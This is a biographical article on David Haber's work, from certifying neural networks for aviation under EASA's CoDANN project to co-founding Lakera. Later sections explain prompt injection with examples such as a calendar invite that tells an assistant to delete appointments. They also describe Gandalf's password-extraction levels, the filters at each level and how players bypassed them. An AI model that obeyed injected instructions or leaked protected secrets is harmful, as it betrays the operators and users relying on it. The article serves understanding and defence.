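# David Haber's career from aviation AI at Daedalean to co-founding Lakera

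## Haber's education, first jobs and move to Daedalean

David Haber is a machine learning engineer and company founder in Zurich. He is not the David Haber who is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He is known mainly for Lakera, which he co-founded in 2021 to protect applications that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Lakera also made Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. More than one million people have used it, according to Swisspreneur's *EP #506* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview with Haber. The security company Check Point bought Lakera in 2025, and Haber's entry in The Org's company staff directory, *David Haber*, lists his current title as VP AI Security.

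Before Lakera, Haber spent four years at Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that aimed to build an autopilot able to replace the human pilot. He says that learning there how hard it is to make AI safe led him to co-found Lakera.

Most of the dates for these early years come from Stackforce's *David Haber*, a recruitment site's copy of a career profile in Haber's own words. Course leaflets, talk announcements and a press release confirm his employers, but rarely the months he worked for them.

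### Imperial College and Soma Analytics

Haber went to school in Berlin and then studied computer science at Imperial College London from 2009 to 2013, graduating with an MEng, a master's degree that British students take straight from school. In 2012 he spent about five months as a software intern at Deutsche Bank in Singapore. *Introduction to Data Science for Finance*, an undated leaflet from Cognitir, the training company he later helped to start, gives the fullest description of his studies. It lists first-class honours, a focus on statistical machine learning (getting programs to find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules), work as a teaching assistant, and his internship work on speeding up large payment systems.

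Haber co-wrote two conference papers at Imperial. *Real-time movement prediction for improved control of neuroprosthetic devices* (Thomik, Haber and Faisal, 2013) dealt with artificial limbs and similar devices that take their commands from the user's body. Haber was first author of the second paper, *Unsupervised Time Series Segmentation for High-Dimensional Body Sensor Network Data Streams* (Haber, Thomik and Faisal, 2014), which presented a way to divide data from body-worn sensors into segments that each correspond to one kind of behaviour, without labelled examples. Such sensors generate millions of readings, and the statistical methods then in favour became too slow at several million data points. The new method combined three simpler steps: compressing many measurements into a few, searching approximately for likely break points, and comparing the segments over time. Its running time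 grew only in proportion to the number of samples, with 18 measurements per sample. On an artificial data stream for which the correct segments were known, more than 86% of the method's segments matched them.

According to his profile, Haber joined Soma Analytics as lead engineer in February 2014 and left in April 2016. Johann Huber, Peter Schneider and Christopher Lorenz had founded the company after a friend of Huber's developed depression, which Huber attributed to work stress. Tech.eu's *Is your work stressing you out?* (2015), a sponsored article, reported that the company had "10+ people" across offices in London and Munich.

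Soma's product was Kelaa, a smartphone app that employers offered to their staff. It estimated stress from emotion in the user's voice and movement during sleep, both detected by the phone's sensors, and then gave advice on topics such as sleep and mindfulness. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, also lists a module that pooled anonymous data so that HR departments could spot unusual stress in particular parts of a company.

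In his profile, Haber describes his job there as "safety-critical deep learning for on-device healthcare diagnostics". Deep learning is machine learning with large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. "On-device" matches what others wrote about Kelaa, and the EU record mentions a diagnostic module. "Safety-critical", a term only Haber uses, fits less well with an app that gave office workers tips on sleep hygiene.

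Soma later received a German prize for privacy abuses because it pooled data for employers. In their citation, BigBrotherAwards' *Soma Analytics* (2018), the organisers objected to giving employers their employees' health data and doubted that the data would stay anonymous once the figures pointed to single departments. Haber had left two years earlier, and the citation does not name him. But Soma was already using pooled data for its corporate customers in 2015, while he was its lead engineer.

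In January 2019 the genetic testing company Prenetics (2019) announced that it had bought the Kelaa app "and associated assets". Haber's profile uses the less precise phrase "acquired by Prenetics".

### Cognitir

Haber started Cognitir in August 2015, while still working at Soma. The company taught programming and data analysis to business people, and his partner was Neal Kumar, a former investment banker with an MBA from London Business School. The two-day finance course in the leaflet assumed no knowledge of programming. It began with basic Python, then covered share-price data, regression (fitting a line to data to make predictions) and clustering (grouping similar items). The course directory Findcourses, in an entry that reads like the company's own text, gives Cognitir's earlier name as Import Classes and lists students from Wharton and Harvard Business School and staff from McKinsey,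 JPMorgan and Microsoft.

Haber is the only source for how well the business did. He writes that he built it on evenings and weekends, without investors, and that it reached "millions in revenue" and drew an offer from a leading Wall Street education firm, which he does not name. He calls himself the founder, but his entry at The Org uses "co-founded", which seems more accurate given Kumar's involvement.

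According to his profile, Haber left Cognitir in June 2018, which roughly fits the leaflets. The finance leaflet lists him as head of products and technology. Cognitir's *Introduction to Python for Business and Finance*, which links to a 2018 ranking of programming languages, lists Kumar as managing the products and Haber only as one of the course's two developers.

### Daedalean

Luuk van Dijk and Anna Chernova founded Daedalean. Van Dijk has a doctorate in physics and had worked as a software engineer at Google and on flight software at SpaceX, according to The Org's *Luuk van Dijk*. Chernova is a mathematical biologist and licensed helicopter pilot. The Org dates the founding to 2015, but the company has always given 2016. The journalist Elan Head also gave 2016 in *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot* (2019), after interviewing van Dijk.

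Haber worked at Daedalean from October 2016 to December 2020. In his profile summary he writes "We started Daedalean", which would make him a founder, but in the entry for the job he describes himself as the "first employee", in charge of all AI work. He probably wrote "we" as an early employee, because the job entry agrees with what is known about the founders and his start date makes it plausible. However, that entry also rests on his word.

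His title also varies between sources. He is listed as Head of Deep Learning in the announcements of two talks, *Opportunities and Challenges when Building AI for Autonomous Flight* (Haber, 2020) in early 2020 and *Certifying Neural Networks for Autonomous Flight* (Edge AI and Vision Alliance, 2020) a few months later. A company press release issued between the two, which survives as Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), lists him as Head of ML (machine learning). Later profiles use "Head of AI". These could all be names for one job. The 2020 documents establish that he ran the machine learning side of the company and spoke for it in public.

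Haber later exaggerated how long he had worked on autonomous flight. In Pulse 2.0's *Lakera*, an interview datable from its contents to late 2023, he said that he and his co-founder Matthias Kraft had "spent the last decade building autonomous flight systems". By his own dates, he had done so for four years and two months.

Daedalean aimed to build a system that could "completely replace the human pilot", first in the small electric air taxis that several manufacturers were then developing. Van Dijk and Chernova began with the list of tasks required for a commercial helicopter licence and estimated that 30 to 40 percent of them depend on the pilot's eyesight. Because of this, and because aviation rules are based on the pilot being able to see, the company started with cameras.

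Daedalean's products included a landing guidance system and a traffic detection system. The landing system finds a runway or helipad in the camera image and works out the aircraft's position relative to it. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's later chief executive, told Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* that a helipad can carry a symbol similar to a QR code, though the ordinary painted "H" also works. The traffic detection system looks for other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position. Both systems were meant to assist human pilots at first and replace them later. By mid-2019 Daedalean had tried its vision system on an electric multicopter made by Volocopter, but the system did not steer the aircraft.

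In December 2019 Daedalean had more than 30 software engineers, as well as avionics specialists and pilots. It had grown to over 150 specialists by August 2025, when the drone and missile maker Destinus agreed to buy it for 180 million Swiss francs (about 225 million dollars) in cash and stock (Tech.eu, *UAV Destinus acquires Daedalean in $225M deal to boost AI capabilities*). Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January that the purchase was complete, while Haber's profile gives the date as November 2025. Haber had left almost five years before the sale. Destinus said civil aviation work would continue, but most of the uses it listed were military, including guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles.

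### Why a trained network does not fit the rules for aviation software

Daedalean's systems are neural networks, and aviation authorities had written their rules for a different kind of program. Take a network that has to find a runway in a picture. The picture enters as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. A first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, the weights, adds up the results and puts each sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the output of the first, and so on until the last layer produces the position of the runway. Each layer computes

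y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of weights, b a list of constants, f the simple function and y the list going out. Daedalean used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of the picture and so can recognise a shape wherever it appears.

Engineers choose the data, the number of layers and the training procedure, but an algorithm sets the network's weights. During training, the network receives pictures that people have already labeled with the right answer. The algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this for a great many pictures. The finished network's behavior depends on the many weights set this way.

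In conventional aviation software, by contrast, programmers write code to meet stated requirements. One of the main demands of the governing standard, DO-178C, is traceability. Suppose a requirement states that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes the few lines that check the altitude and gear and sound the alarm. The developer then records which lines serve that requirement and which tests exercise them. The links must work in both directions, so that an inspector can find missing functions as well as code that serves no requirement and might do something nobody intended.

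This breaks down with a neural network, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in detail in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. The code is short and easy to trace, since it only multiplies and adds, but the behaviour depends on the weights, and no one can point to the weights that implement "detect a runway in haze". Measuring how much of the code the tests have run does not help either. In an ordinary program this reveals untested branches, but a network runs the same few lines for every picture. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input was enough to reach 100% coverage, which makes the score worthless as evidence. Haber raised the same difficulty with his audiences in 2020, asking how to test the rare cases when the possible inputs are endless and any mistake may be fatal.

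Neural networks like Daedalean's give the same answer every time they process the same picture, because engineers freeze the weights after training. Van Dijk called the contrary belief a basic misconception. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) relies on that belief when it argues that repeating a test cannot verify a system that is "non-deterministic by design", so its argument fails for these networks. The paper is more convincing when it observes that there is no detailed design between the requirements and the trained weights for an inspector to follow.

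How much this matters depends on what happens if the software fails. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues showed that a network could meet every objective at level D, provided that it does not keep learning in operation and that its developers treat training as part of designing the wider system, before the software process begins. This is possible because level D does not require traceability down to the detailed design. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the demonstrations had reached level C for a few applications, such as reading runway signs.

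An autopilot with no human to take over must be far more reliable. In his profile, Haber describes the goal at Daedalean as "10^-9 AI", a reference to the usual limit on catastrophic failures in airliners, roughly one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so test flights alone can't prove that an autopilot meets that limit.

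Daedalean's timetable slipped even at the lower levels. An earlier roadmap on a Daedalean web page put level C approval for traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, and level B approval for a system that could land the aircraft itself in an emergency in 2024. In the summer of 2025, Gouverneur still hoped for a first certificate by the end of that year. Destinus described the technology as "certified" in January 2026 but did not name a certificate.

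Van Dijk's approach in 2019 had been to narrow the problem by training Daedalean's networks only on the ground. A network would also have to detect and report any picture unlike anything in its training, instead of guessing at a landing strip. He expected most of the existing safety process to carry over, with new rules needed only for the requirements on the part of the system containing the network. Daedalean was already working on a proposal for those rules with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in a project Haber led for the company.

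## The 2019 to 2020 project with EASA on certifying neural networks

The project with EASA is Haber's main documented work in aviation. It ran from July 2019 to March 2020 under the title "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks" (CoDANN) and led to a 135-page report. The partners published a 104-page extract. According to the press release at Airscope, Haber led the work for Daedalean, and Guillaume Soudain, a senior software expert, led it for EASA. EASA named neither man in its own announcement. A group of experts from both sides did the work, so it is hard to credit particular ideas to Haber.

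The project's legal basis was an Innovation Partnership Contract, which gives a company access to EASA's expertise and lets the agency learn about a technology early enough to find gaps in its rules. EASA was then drawing up its first plan for AI in aviation, which it published in February 2020. Part of that plan was learning assurance, a set of planned steps, from data collection to deployment, that provide evidence that a trained model will perform as required. CoDANN was the first attempt to work out what those steps should be.

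### The questions in Haber's talks

Haber presented the project at two events in 2020, one before the report came out and one after. According to the abstract of his first talk, he raised the problem of rare cases and asked how a developer could prove that its training and test data were exhaustive. He also asked how to convince regulators that a network was robust to adversarial attacks, which are changes to an input meant to make the network fail. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance used the same questions to announce his May talk.

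No data set can be literally exhaustive. The number of possible black-and-white pictures with a million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has about 2.4 million digits. A developer can only argue that the test pictures represent those the aircraft will encounter, and then use statistics to estimate how often the network will be wrong, which is the approach CoDANN took.

### The W-shaped process

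Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side shows them breaking the requirements for a system into requirements for its parts, until programmers can write the code. The right side shows them testing the parts, and then the whole system, against those requirements. CoDANN added a second V for the learning, which turns the drawing into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the report on the follow-up project, describes each step.

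CoDANN used Daedalean's landing guidance system as its example. The fullest public description of it is in Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report on Daedalean's later project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One network finds runways in the camera image. Once the system locks on to one, a second network measures that runway's outline in an enlarged section of the image. Conventional software uses the outline to calculate the aircraft's position and its deviation from the planned descent.

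The first step, as for any other aircraft system, is to set requirements for where the system must work and how accurate it must be. Daedalean limited this system to hard-surface runways, in daylight and in weather clear enough for a pilot to fly by sight.

In data management, engineers collect, label and process pictures that match those requirements. They use a training set to adjust the weights and a validation set to compare candidate networks, and hold back a test set for the end. They must show that the data cover the required range of distances, angles, light and places. If no picture shows a wet runway in low sun, later tests cannot reveal how the network handles one. Daedalean added computer-generated runways to its real pictures.

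In the next step, learning process management, the engineers prepare for training. They decide how to measure errors, which network designs to try, how to choose between them, and which software and computers to use. Settling this in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. The engineers then repeatedly adjust the networks and compare them on the validation set until one is left.

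To verify the learning process, the engineers run that one network on the test set. They have to show how well it generalizes to data it was not trained on, and where it fails. For the landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues examined the pictures on which the network made its worst errors. They also blurred parts of runway pictures to measure how much each part affected the network's answer. The safety assessment of the whole system includes what the engineers learn about failures.

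Cima and colleagues acknowledged that CoDANN's original wording on this step was "somewhat misleading", because the test set must not be used in the cycle of training and comparing networks. A developer who tries many networks on the same test pictures may choose one that did well on them only by chance.

Implementation means moving the network to the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines used for training. The move can change the results slightly, for instance if the aircraft's computer is smaller and stores the weights with fewer digits. Engineers therefore have to verify the network again after the move, checking whether it is still as accurate as in the laboratory, how much memory it uses, and how fast it runs. The landing system, for example, has to process ten pictures a second.

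Next, an independent check of the data and learning must show that the engineers used the data correctly throughout and that the data fit the requirements. The check could reveal, for example, that pictures from one landing approach were in both the training set and the test set, which would make the results look better than they are. Finally, the engineers test the system against its original requirements, again by conventional methods.

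An inspector can trace a requirement only to the pictures collected for it and the test results on those pictures, because the process does not make the weights readable.

### How much testing a guarantee takes

A test score only estimates how often the network will be right in flight. In slides on the project, EASA called a guarantee of generalization "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. A worked example, using illustrative numbers that are not from CoDANN, shows roughly what such a guarantee requires.

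Suppose a camera takes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. A network that is right on 99.9% of them is still wrong about 36 times an hour.

Now suppose that engineers want to confirm the error rate by testing one fixed network on n independent pictures and marking each answer right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep that chance below δ, they need

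n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 38,000 pictures, or roughly an hour of video. But a margin of one percentage point is ten times the error rate the engineers are trying to confirm, so a network that scored 99.9% could really be wrong on 1.1% of frames, or almost 400 times an hour. A margin 100 times smaller needs 10,000 times as much data, so ε = 0.0001 takes about 380 million pictures, or 440 days of continuous video.

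Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it holds for any error rate. Other methods need less data when errors are very rare. If the network made no mistakes, about 69,000 independent pictures would be enough to show with 99.9% confidence that its true error rate was below 0.0001. A network that is wrong on one picture in a thousand would almost certainly fail that test. Comparing several networks on the same test set requires more data. For 100 networks, the number of pictures required by Hoeffding's bound rises from 38,000 to about 61,000.

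None of this comes close to a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The safety case for a system that critical has to rest on more than the network's accuracy.

### Filtering and input monitoring

The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent, which successive video frames are not. Frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. If conditions stay much the same for two seconds at a time, 20 frames count as roughly one test, and an hour of video contains about 1,800 tests instead of 36,000. For this reason, Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the landing system's errors persisted.

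Filtering also helps less when errors persist across frames. Daedalean passes the network's output to conventional software that tracks the aircraft's position. An aircraft cannot jump 50 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so the software can largely disregard a frame that implies it did. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the unfiltered output with a moving average and with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from past motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement.

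Suppose that the guidance fails only when three frames in a row are wrong. If errors were independent and occurred once in a thousand frames, this would happen about once in 28,000 hours. But the 36 hourly errors could also occur in one unbroken stretch of 3.6 seconds, perhaps just before touchdown, and the filter would then help very little. A developer therefore has to measure how errors cluster before claiming any benefit from filtering.

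Input monitoring uses a separate component to check whether each picture resembles those for which the test results hold. If it does not, the system can withhold its guidance. A pilot who knows that the guidance is gone can look out of the window or fly another circuit, but wrong guidance without a warning may lead the aircraft into the ground. In their safety assessment, Balduzzi and colleagues traced what could cause guidance to be wrong or lost without a warning to the pilot. They also measured how often the monitor was mistaken, since any unfamiliar picture it misses goes through to the network.

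Haber's question about adversarial attacks is harder to answer this way. The statistical guarantee applies to pictures drawn at random from the expected flying conditions, but an attacker would choose the picture most likely to cause a failure, and testing more ordinary pictures does not remove that risk.

### Limits and objections

The press release on Airscope claimed that CoDANN's calculations showed "the feasibility of guaranteeing safety for neural networks". Daedalean had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but EASA (2021) later wrote that the project had shown such use to be feasible. The work had considered one example under certain assumptions, and EASA still had to generalise it. Haber himself said in the release that "more work is required to bring neural networks to full certification".

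CoDANN was research and did not bind EASA to approve anything. According to the disclaimer in the CoDANN II report, nothing in the report is binding advice or should create expectations of a future certification.

The guarantees also hold only for conditions like those in the test data. If Daedalean had tested its landing system only in summer, the results would not apply to snowy conditions, however many pictures it had used. The monitor is meant to catch such cases, but engineers can test it only on the kinds of unfamiliar pictures they have thought of.

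The approach has some outside support. DEEL, a French and Canadian research group whose members include Airbus and Thales, published a white paper in 2021 whose findings Cima and colleagues considered compatible with CoDANN. Developers had also tried the W-shaped process on other aviation systems.

CoDANN dealt with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. EASA and the standards committees have had to do separate work on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Daedalean has sometimes claimed a broader scope for the framework. In an interview for *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, called the framework "universal" and said it applied to any machine learning process. The limit to supervised learning is also relevant to Haber's later claim that aviation standards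 carry over to language models.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reported that the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or follow how they reach their decisions. The ECA was responding to EASA's later draft rules, not to CoDANN, but its objection also applies to the W-shaped process, because test results do not show how a network reached a particular decision.

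Gouverneur answers worries about unpredictability by pointing out that Daedalean freezes its networks' weights. Frozen weights make the networks repeatable, which is useful for testing but doesn't meet the ECA's demand for understanding. CoDANN II reviewed methods of explaining a network's output. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the draft rules, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

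### From CoDANN to the rules of 2026

EASA and Daedalean began CoDANN II in July 2020 and finished it in May 2021, using Daedalean's traffic detection system as the example. After the first project's focus on the theory of generalization, CoDANN II dealt with preserving a network's performance on the aircraft's computer. It also examined input monitoring and filtering in more detail. Haber left Daedalean in December 2020, about halfway through the project. He is not among the report's 13 listed authors, who include Soudain and Daedalean's founder Luuk van Dijk.

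CoDANN influenced EASA's own guidance. In April 2021 the agency published a draft for "Level 1" systems, which assist a human, and used Daedalean's landing system as one of its examples. EASA issued the guidance that December, 21 months after the joint research report set out the W-shaped process. The guidance describes that process and "requires compliance with it", according to Avionics News (2023). A second edition added "Level 2" systems, which cooperate with people. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third edition, which covers reinforcement learning and the advanced automation of Level 3.

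The FAA tried the process on a real aircraft in a project with Daedalean that ran from September 2020 to September 2021. On 31 March 2021, the partners tested the landing system in Florida on a Cessna 182, a small propeller aircraft. The report's summary lists two flights and 18 approaches, though its appendix has plots for 20. Daedalean wrote the report and concluded that the system "performed well" and that the company understood the failures. It also compared the W-shaped process with the objectives of DO-178C. The FAA published the results with a notice that they were not its policy. Haber is not an author of this report either.

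Binding rules have taken much longer. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, with general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026. EASA originally planned a second proposal for 2026, which is to apply the standards to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The first proposal does not cover Daedalean's original goal, an autopilot that replaces the pilot.

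The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked since 2019 on a document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to its slides, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard was still a draft in October 2026, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a new target of 31 December. The page also lists a supplement on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

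No certificate for a Daedalean neural network system is publicly known. The closest candidate is PilotEye, a traffic detection system Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. By October 2025, PilotEye had passed two of the four audits it needed from EASA and the FAA, and AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet won certification in civil aviation. Three months later, Destinus used the word "certified" without naming a certificate.

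## Lakera from 2021 to 2024: founding, the Gandalf game and venture funding

Haber founded Lakera in Zurich with Matthias Kraft and Mateo Rojas-Carulla within months of leaving Daedalean. The company existed by 4 May 2021, when it passed a resolution on its share capital, according to the commercial register data in Moneyhouse's *Lakera AI AG*. Its registered purpose is to develop and sell AI software and to advise on AI, which covers both its first product and the one it became known for.

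### The founders and their first product

Kraft had worked with Haber at Daedalean as head of visual positioning, according to *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*, a post by Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues for Citi's venture arm. His profile on ZenML's podcast site, *Matthias Kraft*, credits him with a "vision-based GPS equivalent". His doctorate in theoretical physics at Imperial College London was on a technique for designing optical devices such as invisibility cloaks.

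Rojas-Carulla came from outside aviation. He took a doctorate in machine learning in a joint Cambridge-Tübingen programme. His student page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Mateo Rojas-Carulla*, lists his main subject as transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned from one kind of data to another. He was especially interested in what happens when the data change after training, which is the problem input monitoring is meant to catch in an aircraft. He had also worked as a quantitative analyst at Credit Suisse and a software engineer at Google, and had done research at Facebook, according to The Org's *Mateo Rojas*.

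Haber was chief executive. In August 2022 Rojas-Carulla was chief technology officer and Kraft was chief product officer, according to the notes to their ZenML interview, *Safe and Testable Computer Vision with Lakera* (2022). By July 2024 they had swapped roles, according to Goldman's Fortune article *Lakera snags $20 million* (2024). Rojas-Carulla later became chief scientist.

Shortly after Lakera's formal launch in October 2023, Haber told Pulse 2.0 that the company "started in the computer vision space in 2021". The 2022 interview, recorded before ChatGPT came out, was also about testing computer vision. The three founders therefore can't have started the company to fill a gap in security after seeing the rapid rise of large language models, as Lakera (2023) wrote in its launch announcement. Lakera also credited them there with a decade of machine learning for aerospace and healthcare,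 which doesn't fit what is known of Rojas-Carulla's career.

Lakera's first product, MLTest, checked image-recognition models before their developers released them. It ran in the automated pipelines that software teams use to test each code change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lakera and Deasie raise funding* (2023). Lakera made versions for digital pathology and radiology. The radiology version tested whether a model still worked when scans contained artefacts or varied in other ways. The company also helped write recommendations on test data for medical imaging, covering how many images a developer needs and how to deal with rare cases. In 2021 it won the start-up category of a safety award from the German inspection company DEKRA for its validation platform, according to Plushcap's *Lakera Wins the "Startups" Category at the DEKRA Award 2021*, a summary of Lakera's own post.

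MLTest continued Haber's aviation work quite directly, since the W-shaped process also depends on showing that the test images cover the conditions in which the system will be used. How well it sold is not publicly known. Lakera turned to language models in the first half of 2023 because, Haber says, their security "was going to become a major pain point". The company still offered MLTest in July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lakera AI raises $20M to ward off malicious prompts* (2024).

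### Prompt injection and Lakera Guard

Companies set up a language model for a particular job by giving it instructions in ordinary language, called the system prompt. Suppose an online bookshop instructs its chatbot to answer only questions about orders. A customer then tells the chatbot to forget about orders and write a poem about cats, and it does. This is called prompt injection. It is possible because the model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's message as text, and nothing inside the model strictly separates commands from material to work on.

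The weakness that produces a harmless poem matters more when the model can read company files or send messages. The instructions can also arrive indirectly, in a web page or document that the model processes. In *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*, a September 2023 podcast from the software security company Snyk, Haber gave the example of a calendar invitation containing instructions for an AI assistant to delete the user's appointments. He thought "injection" was an unfortunate name and preferred to compare the problem to arbitrary code execution, in which an outsider can run any program on someone else's computer.

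In August 2023, Lakera released a test version of Lakera Guard, which screens a language model's prompts and answers. The customer's application sends each prompt to Guard, where Lakera's own models judge whether it looks like an attack. If it does, the application can refuse it before the language model acts on it. Guard also checks the model's answers because some problems are clearer there. For instance, an innocent-looking question might produce an answer containing another customer's address.

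The first version was for question-and-answer applications and also checked for personal data, unsuitable content and made-up facts. Customers can add their own rules, such as a ban on discussing competitors.

Haber argues that the protection should sit outside the model because the model's maker cannot know what counts as misbehaviour in every product. An answer that is fine in one application may be wrong in a children's toy. This is a fair point, but it also serves Lakera's commercial interest, since the company sells this kind of protection.

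### Gandalf

Gandalf began at an internal Lakera hackathon in April 2023, where one team built defences to keep a language model from revealing a password and another tried to extract it. Lakera put the game online in May. Snyk's programme notes call Haber the game's creator, but Lakera says one of its scientists, Václav Volhejn, designed the first version, and it names Max Mathys as another original developer.

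The original game has seven levels, which Lakera's *Who is Gandalf* explains. At the first, the model is given the password and no instruction to hide it, so the player need only ask. At the second, the system prompt includes an instruction not to reveal the password. The third adds a filter that blocks any answer containing the password, but this fails if the model gives it in a disguised form. At the fourth, a second language model checks the whole exchange for leaks. The fifth blocks questions containing the words "password" or "secret", the sixth uses a second model to check whether the question is about the password, and the seventh combines several of these checks. About 8% of players got past the seventh level in the first weeks.

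Haber told Goldman that using ChatGPT to secure ChatGPT was a "terrible idea". Gandalf's results only partly support this. The game's fourth and sixth levels both used one GPT model to check another. Players beat the sixth so easily that Lakera was surprised, but the fourth was among the hardest in the game.

The game was useful to Lakera because it produced data that was labelled automatically. A player has to enter the correct password to move up a level, so the company can see which attempts worked without having anyone judge them. Lakera sorted the attempts into about ten categories and combined them with public data and its own research to train Guard. Haber said that clear patterns recurred across versions of the game, in almost endless variations, and that familiar attacks reached newly launched customer systems within minutes.

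Gandalf drew about nine million interactions from over 200,000 people in its first 20 days. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who was stuck on level seven, called it "a great teaching tool" in his 2023 blog post *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills*. Lakera says Microsoft has used it in security training.

Some of the company's later figures are less reliable. In its July 2024 funding announcement, Lakera (2024) reported "over 250 thousand unique users" for Gandalf in one paragraph and more than one million in another. The higher number is more plausible, because Lakera had already counted half a million by October 2023. Lakera also claimed in the announcement that the game produced at least 100,000 "uniquely new attacks" a day. But players submitted only about 107,000 prompts a day on average, according to Lakera's *Gandalf new UI and enhanced AI security education*, so almost every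 prompt would have had to be a new attack. Goldman's figure of tens of thousands is easier to believe.

### Funding, customers and staff

Lakera's first known funding round raised $10 million. The Swiss venture capital firm Redalpine led it, and Fly Ventures and Inovia Capital also invested. Lakera announced the round on 12 October 2023 but had closed it months earlier. *Lakera to raise $10 million in seed funding* (2023), an entry in Nordic 9's deal database, lists it under 7 June, two months before Guard's test version came out.

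The individual investors included the co-founders of Snyk, the security chief of Palo Alto Networks, a senior vice-president of Datadog and Ariel Lüdi, former chief executive of the software company Hybris. Nordic 9 lists Guy Podjarny of Snyk, who hosted the September podcast, among them. So Haber was interviewed by one of his own investors, though Podjarny raised the most serious objection to his approach.

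Nordic 9 also lists a Daniel Graf, presumably the man Lakera appointed as president in January 2024. Graf, who was born in Switzerland and lives in the United States, had led product development at Uber and work on Google Maps. Lakera (2024) said he would work on strategy and expansion. The company was then planning an office in San Francisco, and Haber said it had doubled its staff in a year. It had 70 employees by September 2025, according to Techzine.

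The second round, announced on 24 July 2024, raised $20 million. The European firm Atomico led it and took a board seat, and Citi Ventures, Dropbox Ventures and Redalpine also invested. Lakera said it had raised $30 million in total but did not disclose its valuation.

CRN's *Check Point To Buy AI Cybersecurity Startup Lakera* gives the second round as $21 million, in August 2024. The July figure of $20 million is better supported, since Atomico's law firm, Proskauer (2024), gave the same amount the day after the announcement. A total of $40 million has also circulated, but Tech.eu's *Lakera AI* lists only these two rounds, with a combined value of about €28 million, which is consistent with a total of $30 million.

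In 2023 Lakera named the model developer Cohere as a customer, along with unnamed Fortune 500 companies. In 2024 Goldman listed Dropbox and Citi as customers, whose venture arms had just invested in the company. Atomico partner Sasha Vidiborskiy said that more than 35% of the Fortune 100 had approached Lakera, which indicates interest rather than sales.

### The paper "Gandalf the Red"

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) is Lakera's fullest public account of its research. It appeared in January 2025 and later at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its 26 authors, all from Lakera, include Haber, Kraft and Rojas-Carulla. The list is alphabetical, so Haber's place in the middle doesn't show what he contributed.

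Pfister and colleagues objected to the usual way of testing defences, which is to run a fixed list of known attacks and count how many get through. Real attackers see what failed and try something else. A defence that blocked every message would also score perfectly on such a test while making the application unusable.

Their threat model therefore has a developer, an attacker and an ordinary user. Attackers and users each send a series of messages, called a session, and can react to the answers they get. Security, Q, is the share of attackers who never succeed in their session. Utility, R, is the share of ordinary sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer tries to make

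V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

as large as possible, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to usefulness. With λ at 0.5, an application that blocks everything scores 0.5, because Q is 1 and R is 0. So does an undefended one that every attacker beats. A defence that stops 80% of attackers and leaves 90% of ordinary sessions alone scores 0.85.

To represent attackers, the researchers used a special version of Gandalf that ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. They randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot limited to certain topics. To represent ordinary users, they took 1,000 everyday prompts from a public collection and wrote 60 harmless ones that were likely to set off the defences.

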